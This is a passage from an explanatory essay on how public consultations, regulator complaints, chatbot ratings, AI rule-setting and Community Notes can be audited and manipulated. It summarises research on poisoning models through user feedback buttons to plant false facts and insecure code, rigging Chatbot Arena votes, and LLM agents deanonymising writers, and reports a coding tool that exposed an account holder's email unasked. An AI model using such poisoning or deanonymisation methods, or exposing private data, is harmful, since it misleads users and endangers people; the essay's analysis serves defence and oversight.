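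A hospital manager has much more reason to care if a nurse writes that bed rails are injuring patients on her ward. He wants to find out who wrote it and perhaps frighten other nurses into silence. A council tenant who complains about her housing may fear the same officials who collect her reply. These people need anonymity, so that nobody can tell which comment is theirs, but they don't necessarily need receipt-freeness.

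Receipt-freeness, which prevents participants from proving what they submitted, matters more when somebody is buying or ordering support. A campaign organiser who pays people to comment can check the published file for their comments before paying them. Organisers gain the most from this on platforms that count responses, such as Polis.

Secrecy does harm where the public needs to know who is speaking. A tobacco company that comments on tobacco law should do so under its own name, and voters need a record of how members of parliament vote to hold them to account. A nurse who signs her report also gives officials a way to confirm that she exists. A sensible rule would name organisations and let individuals choose whether to publish their names. But the delivery company's owner could order his drivers to publish theirs, so a consultation where people expect that kind of pressure should keep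 individuals' names secret.

### What each protection costs

| Protection | What can still expose people | What becomes harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only totals and a summary | Totals for very small groups | Whether a comment arrived, and whether the summary is fair |
| Rewording comments with AI | Facts that few people know | Whether the published version keeps the writer's meaning |
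| Publishing comments later | Everything, once they are public | Mistakes, until it may be too late to change the decision |
| Storing names separately | The comments themselves, and any times or numbers that link the two files | Whether senders are real and agreed to speak |

Publishing only totals protects people most, but not completely. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023) argue in *The Still Secret Ballot* that anonymous ballot records reveal no more than the usual vote totals for each precinct. That is reassuring as long as nobody can recover the order of the records, but totals can expose people too. If all four voters in a precinct choose the same candidate, the total reveals how each of them voted. In New York City, mistakes by the election board let researchers work out the choices of hundreds of voters, including the mayor's son, according to The Fulcrum's *Some NYC voters' ballot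 choices revealed by officials' latest error*. A council can reduce the risk by merging any group with fewer than, say, ten people into a larger one.

If a council published hashes instead of comments, strangers couldn't read the comments. But a writer needs the random number added to her comment to check her hash, and anyone who makes her hand it over can check the hash too. The hash and number then act as a receipt that proves what she wrote, much as the random number in a Helios ballot can prove how someone voted. The council could avoid this by having an independent examiner read the comments in confidence and check a sample of the summary against them, though the public would have to trust the examiner.

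AI rewording removes only part of what identifies a writer. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of texts while keeping their meaning. In a set of private peer reviews, the share that Opus 5.5 and Argon could attribute to the right writer fell from about 41% to about 15%. For Reddit comments, Opus 5.5's share fell only from 17% to 10%. Opus 5.5 had also correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers very familiar to it, and it still attributed about 27 or 28 after rewording. The researchers did not test Fable 5.2 on the reworded texts, so a stronger attacker might do better.

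Rewording a comment for its writer could also drop the reason that made it useful. It would be safer to advise the writer and let her make the changes, so that she would still recognise her own words when the council published them. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a tool that identifies authors by style and recommends how to be less recognisable.

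Delay helps when the threat is temporary, for instance if the nurse is about to change jobs, but it does little against identification. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into two halves, a year apart, and tried to match each first half to the right one of 10,000 second halves. They matched a third of the users, and 99% of the matches they made were correct. Each user had written many comments, so a single reply would be harder to link. But models are improving. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 31% of the Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which came out less than two months earlier. Comments that are safe to publish today may not be safe in five years, and the council can't take them back.

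Storing names separately from comments protects people from a nosy clerk or the theft of one file. Georgia kept names and ballots in separate files, but the order of voting linked them. To prevent this, a council would have to remove times, serial numbers and internet addresses from the comments, and someone independent would have to hold the key that links the files. That person could still contact a random sample of senders to ask whether they wrote their comments.

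### The full conversation

When an AI system interviews people or helps them write, its operator may hold far more than they submit. For example, the record can include a complaint that a resident typed about her boss and then left out of her submission.

In 2025, Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of interviews that its AI had conducted with 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues' agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. By the team's own judgement, it got nine right and two wrong, and it refused or gave no answer for the rest. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish papers about the same projects, but a tenant who has complained online about her flat faces a similar risk.

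If users log in, the operator can identify them without an agent. Account details can also turn up unexpectedly. In an early run of Desai and colleagues' experiment, Anthropic's coding tool quoted the account holder's email address while working out who had written a text. The researchers avoided the tool for most of the later tests.

An operator could delete conversations once it has a final comment, but a resident who says that the assistant changed her meaning would then have no evidence. Her rough notes would help settle the dispute, but they are also the most revealing thing she writes. A council could leave them on her phone and store only a hash. She could then prove what her notes said, and the council wouldn't hold a copy that somebody could steal or demand.

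## Do complaints, ratings and public input on AI rules have the same weaknesses?

A council can audit a consultation on a road closure once the deadline for comments has passed. Oversight inputs, such as complaints to a regulator or ratings of a chatbot's answers, have no closing date. Software often sorts them into a queue or uses them to train the next version of a model, so they can have effects before anyone audits them.

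An operator could create artificial closing dates by publishing a hash of each month's complaints and checking a sample. This would expose deletions, but too late to help someone whose urgent complaint had been at the bottom of the queue all month.

### Complaints to a regulator

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about financial companies and forwards them to the company for a reply. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, attributes a fivefold rise by September 2026 to ordinary people using AI, not to fraud, but doesn't say when the rise began. The bureau's own figures, in CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), cover the years to 2025:

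| Year | Complaints | Size of the 2025 total by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | 18.8 times as large |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 6.7 times |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 4 times |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 2.1 times |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | |

Complaints passed about 1.3 million, a fifth of the 2025 total, sometime between 2021 and 2023. The claim of a fivefold rise is therefore about right if it starts around 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. But complaints had already nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

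Most of the growth came from complaints about credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's debts. Credit reporting made up 88% of the 2025 complaints. Those complaints grew more than 37-fold from 2019, while all other complaints grew roughly fourfold. The totals also overstate how many people complained, because someone who finds a mistake can complain about up to four companies in one session.

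The CFPB blames credit repair firms, influencers who give credit advice, and AI tools that help "bad actors" flood the system, but it gives no count of complaints written with AI. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders linked a surge in demand to AI. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and a few involved organised campaigns. Chen credits Schmitz's research for the claim about the CFPB, but in this study the three researchers write that their data can't show how much of any surge AI caused.

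Honest and dishonest complaints can look alike. Suppose Ann finds somebody else's debt on her credit record and asks ChatGPT to write her complaint. A credit repair firm might also use ChatGPT to claim falsely that a client's real debts came from identity theft. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), credit bureaus' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases, so it could reject Ann's complaint as well as the firm's. Other people complain sincerely because somebody has deceived them. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* describes TikTok influencers who told people to file claims for a fictitious settlement with the payment service Zelle. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received roughly 15,000 complaints about Zelle in two months.

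In 2025, companies returned about 469,800 complaints, 8% of those the CFPB had forwarded, because they suspected fraud. One credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these returns. Fraudsters have little reason to concentrate on one bureau, so that bureau probably suspects fraud much more readily than its competitors do. The number of returns is therefore a poor measure of fraud.

Companies also reported correcting a record or giving other non-monetary help in 40% of credit reporting complaints, which suggests that many complaints had substance. But Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) reports that companies have interpreted this category inconsistently, so the figure is also uncertain.

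The CFPB is introducing stronger identity checks, which would make it harder to file complaints in other people's names. Banking Dive reports that it also tells people to complain to the credit bureau first, wait 45 days and then attest that they have done so. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, calls this an apparent effort to stifle complaints and says the law creating the CFPB doesn't require it. The identity checks seem more likely to stop fraud than the attestation, since a fraudster can tick a box as easily as Ann can. Schmitz and colleagues warn that extra hurdles deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most.

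### Ratings of AI models

The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. AI companies like to advertise high rankings, so they have a reason to cheat.

Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to change a model's ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that moving a model up or down one place would take fewer than 1,000. Raising the fifth-placed model by four places would take 3,127 votes, but raising the lowest-ranked model in the study by four places would take only 381, because low-ranked models tend to have fewer votes.

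*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested several rigging strategies on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, rather than on the live site. A few hundred new votes could improve a model's ranking. The average model appeared in about 26,000 of the past votes, so an attacker would need to add only one or two votes for every hundred genuine ones.

A cheat can't choose which models he sees. If the site picked two of 129 models at random, a particular one would appear about once in 65 visits, so casting 381 votes on it would take roughly 25,000 visits. One proposed defence is to monitor these visits for unusual activity. But the vote-rigging study found that a cheat needs far fewer new votes if he also votes on pairs that don't include his model. The study tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. Both studies are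 nearly two years old, and the site may have improved its protection since.

False votes on a ranking mislead its readers, but false ratings can do more damage when a developer trains a model on them. Many chatbots have buttons for marking an answer as good or bad, and developers can train a model to produce more answers like the ones people liked. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user, with only prompts and these buttons, could change a model's behaviour for everyone. They made models absorb invented facts and false financial news, and write less secure code.

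A few hostile ratings may be enough for an attack to succeed because they don't have to outnumber all the others. Suppose a company trains a model on a million ratings, including 40 about a small bank. If an attacker added 40 hostile ratings about the bank, they would make up half of the ratings on that subject but only 0.004% of the total. A company that filtered its ratings or limited each account's influence would be harder to attack, and the study can't show how often an attack would succeed against it.

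Election officials who find a box of forged ballots can remove them and recount. A company can't remove suspect ratings from a trained model in the same way, because the model contains no separate record of what each rating changed. The company would have to return to an earlier version or retrain without the suspect ratings, which it can do only if it kept the earlier version and the ratings.

### Public input on how AI should behave

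AI companies train their models to follow written rules, and some have asked the public to help write them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an early experiment in which about 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers used the votes to select rules, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result.

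The four people who led the project did the rewriting. Anthropic published the public's rules, so outsiders could compare them with the company's own, but they couldn't easily tell whether the model followed them. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow any particular principle. A participant could therefore find her rule in the document without knowing whether it had any effect.

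*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern. This objection is serious for a product used worldwide. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than language models' answers, so no single set of rules would suit all the respondents.

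In 2025, OpenAI tried a different method with about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and gave their reasons. They didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

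OpenAI turned these gaps into proposed rules in two ways. A model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes and kept the ones that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals by hand. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

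OpenAI could shape the outcome in several ways. It chose the prompts, so participants couldn't raise subjects it left out. The 80% figure depends on how a model trained partly on human preferences interpreted a loosely worded document. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules matched what they meant. It admits all of these limits. Some of the internal review was reasonable, since a person judging one conversation at a time can't see whether a permissive rule would help somebody manipulate millions of people.

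Outsiders can check part of this work because OpenAI published the participants' rankings and reasons. HyperAI's catalogue entry, *CA‑1 Human Preference Alignment Dataset*, lists 18,384 evaluations of 1,078 prompts by 1,012 people, or about 17 per prompt. A critic could derive rules from this data and compare them with those OpenAI adopted, but couldn't follow the internal discussion in which OpenAI rejected other rules. OpenAI later released CoVal, a dataset in which participants wrote down what they wanted from an answer to each prompt, so the company has less to guess.

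OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as helping to "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That seems too strong for a survey whose results the company can decline to follow.

### Community Notes

In Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes Community Notes a good test of whether requiring this kind of agreement can resist manipulation.

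The software first places each rater on a line according to past ratings, which in practice mostly runs from left-leaning to right-leaning. It then estimates how helpful a politically neutral rater would find the note and subtracts the general generosity of raters. A note needs a score above 0.40. In a simplified version, where "helpful" counts as 1, the two sides sit equally far from the middle and the generosity is 0.34, two notes might score as follows:

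| Left-leaning raters who say "helpful" | Right-leaning raters who say "helpful" | Overall share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.16 |
| 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 75% | 0.41 |

The neutral estimate is halfway between the two sides' averages, which is 0.5 for the more popular note and 0.75 for the other. The more popular note stays hidden because only one side likes it, and another thousand left-leaning supporters wouldn't change that.

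An attacker therefore needs accounts that appear to disagree. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could create them by giving each account a suitable history of ratings. The paper simulated attacks using real data from X, on notes that already had at least ten ratings but scored below the median. Fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of these notes over the threshold, or 7% if the accounts stayed within the range of positions that the simulated attack had reached. The paper estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

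These figures cover only the core scoring method, and X has other checks that look for groups of accounts acting together. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes for the company that runs it, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The team also added a defence to the live system, which now calculates a second score from raters it asked for an opinion and holds back a note if the two scores differ too much. If the system asked one rater in a hundred, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. Drawing names at random protects a citizens' assembly in the same way.

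X publishes its code and, after two days, the ratings. This helps attackers plan, but it let the researchers find the weakness. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally established what this kind of scoring guarantees, and proposes an additional rule for publishing notes, with explicit guarantees.

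Blocking a note may be easier than forcing one through, because a system that requires agreement gives each side something close to a veto. Blocking notes is also more useful than publishing false ones to anyone who wants to escape criticism. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated 10,750 raters and found that a minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down good notes, even without coordinating, no helpful notes were published. The filter that removes unreliable raters stopped working because the hostile raters had shifted the consensus it relied on. Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones.

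AI programs have been able to propose Community Notes since September 2025, though people still rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran such a program for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all marked the AI's notes as helpful more often than the human ones. Yet only 13% of the AI's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18% of the human ones, probably because the AI's notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), 14.1% of AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human notes and 1.8% of notes that people and AI wrote together, though the joint notes often covered posts that nobody else had written about.

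X's own AI writer now produces 52% of the notes that the platform shows as helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% have only AI notes. The program has to follow the same rules as outside developers' programs, and its code is public. But it drops drafts that it expects raters to reject and deletes notes that are doing badly. This saves volunteers' time but risks losing true notes that are unwelcome. As with the Habermas Machine, people choose only among the texts that the software shows them.

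### When the overseen company runs the channel

An election authority also has an insider problem, since its staff could lose ballots or add false ones. Other people limit what they can do. Rival parties watch the count, several trustees hold parts of the key, and a losing candidate can go to court. A company that collects criticism of its own product doesn't normally face any of these checks:

| Channel | Who can ignore or select input | What outsiders can check |
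|---|---|---|
| CFPB complaints | The agency, and the companies that answer | A public database, which leaves out complaints that companies return as suspected fraud |
| Ratings used for training | The company | Usually nothing |
| OpenAI's survey | The company, from the choice of prompts to the final decision | The participants' rankings and reasons |
| Community Notes | The company, which runs the scoring and writes about half of the helpful notes | The code and the ratings, after two days |

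Community Notes is the easiest of these systems for outsiders to check because critics can run the scoring themselves, though they can't see whether the company has unfairly suspended a volunteer's account. Ratings used for training are the hardest to check. A company could discard every rating that criticised a profitable habit, such as flattering its users, and nobody outside would know.

A government agency can run a complaint channel and still give the companies people complain about influence over it, as the CFPB does. When a credit bureau returns a complaint about itself as suspected fraud, the complaint disappears from the public database. The CFPB also developed its latest reforms with the three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, according to Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026). These companies know the fraud problem well, but they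 also benefit when fewer people complain.

Politicians can also weaken a channel. According to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), the agency's acting director issued a stop-work order while the administration was trying to fire nearly all of its staff, and a backlog of 16,000 complaints reportedly built up. The CFPB has since recovered, and 97% of the complaints it forwarded to companies in 2025 went out within a day.

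The CFPB could check the fraud accusations cheaply by contacting a random sample of the people whose complaints were rejected. As with an audit of a summary, about 300 checks would probably find a genuine complaint even if only 1% were genuine. Larger samples from each bureau would show whether one was rejecting more honest complaints than the others. For ratings and surveys, a company could send an independent body a copy of each response as it arrives. The body could compare those copies with the responses the company used, much as a second trustee keeps an election official from acting alone.
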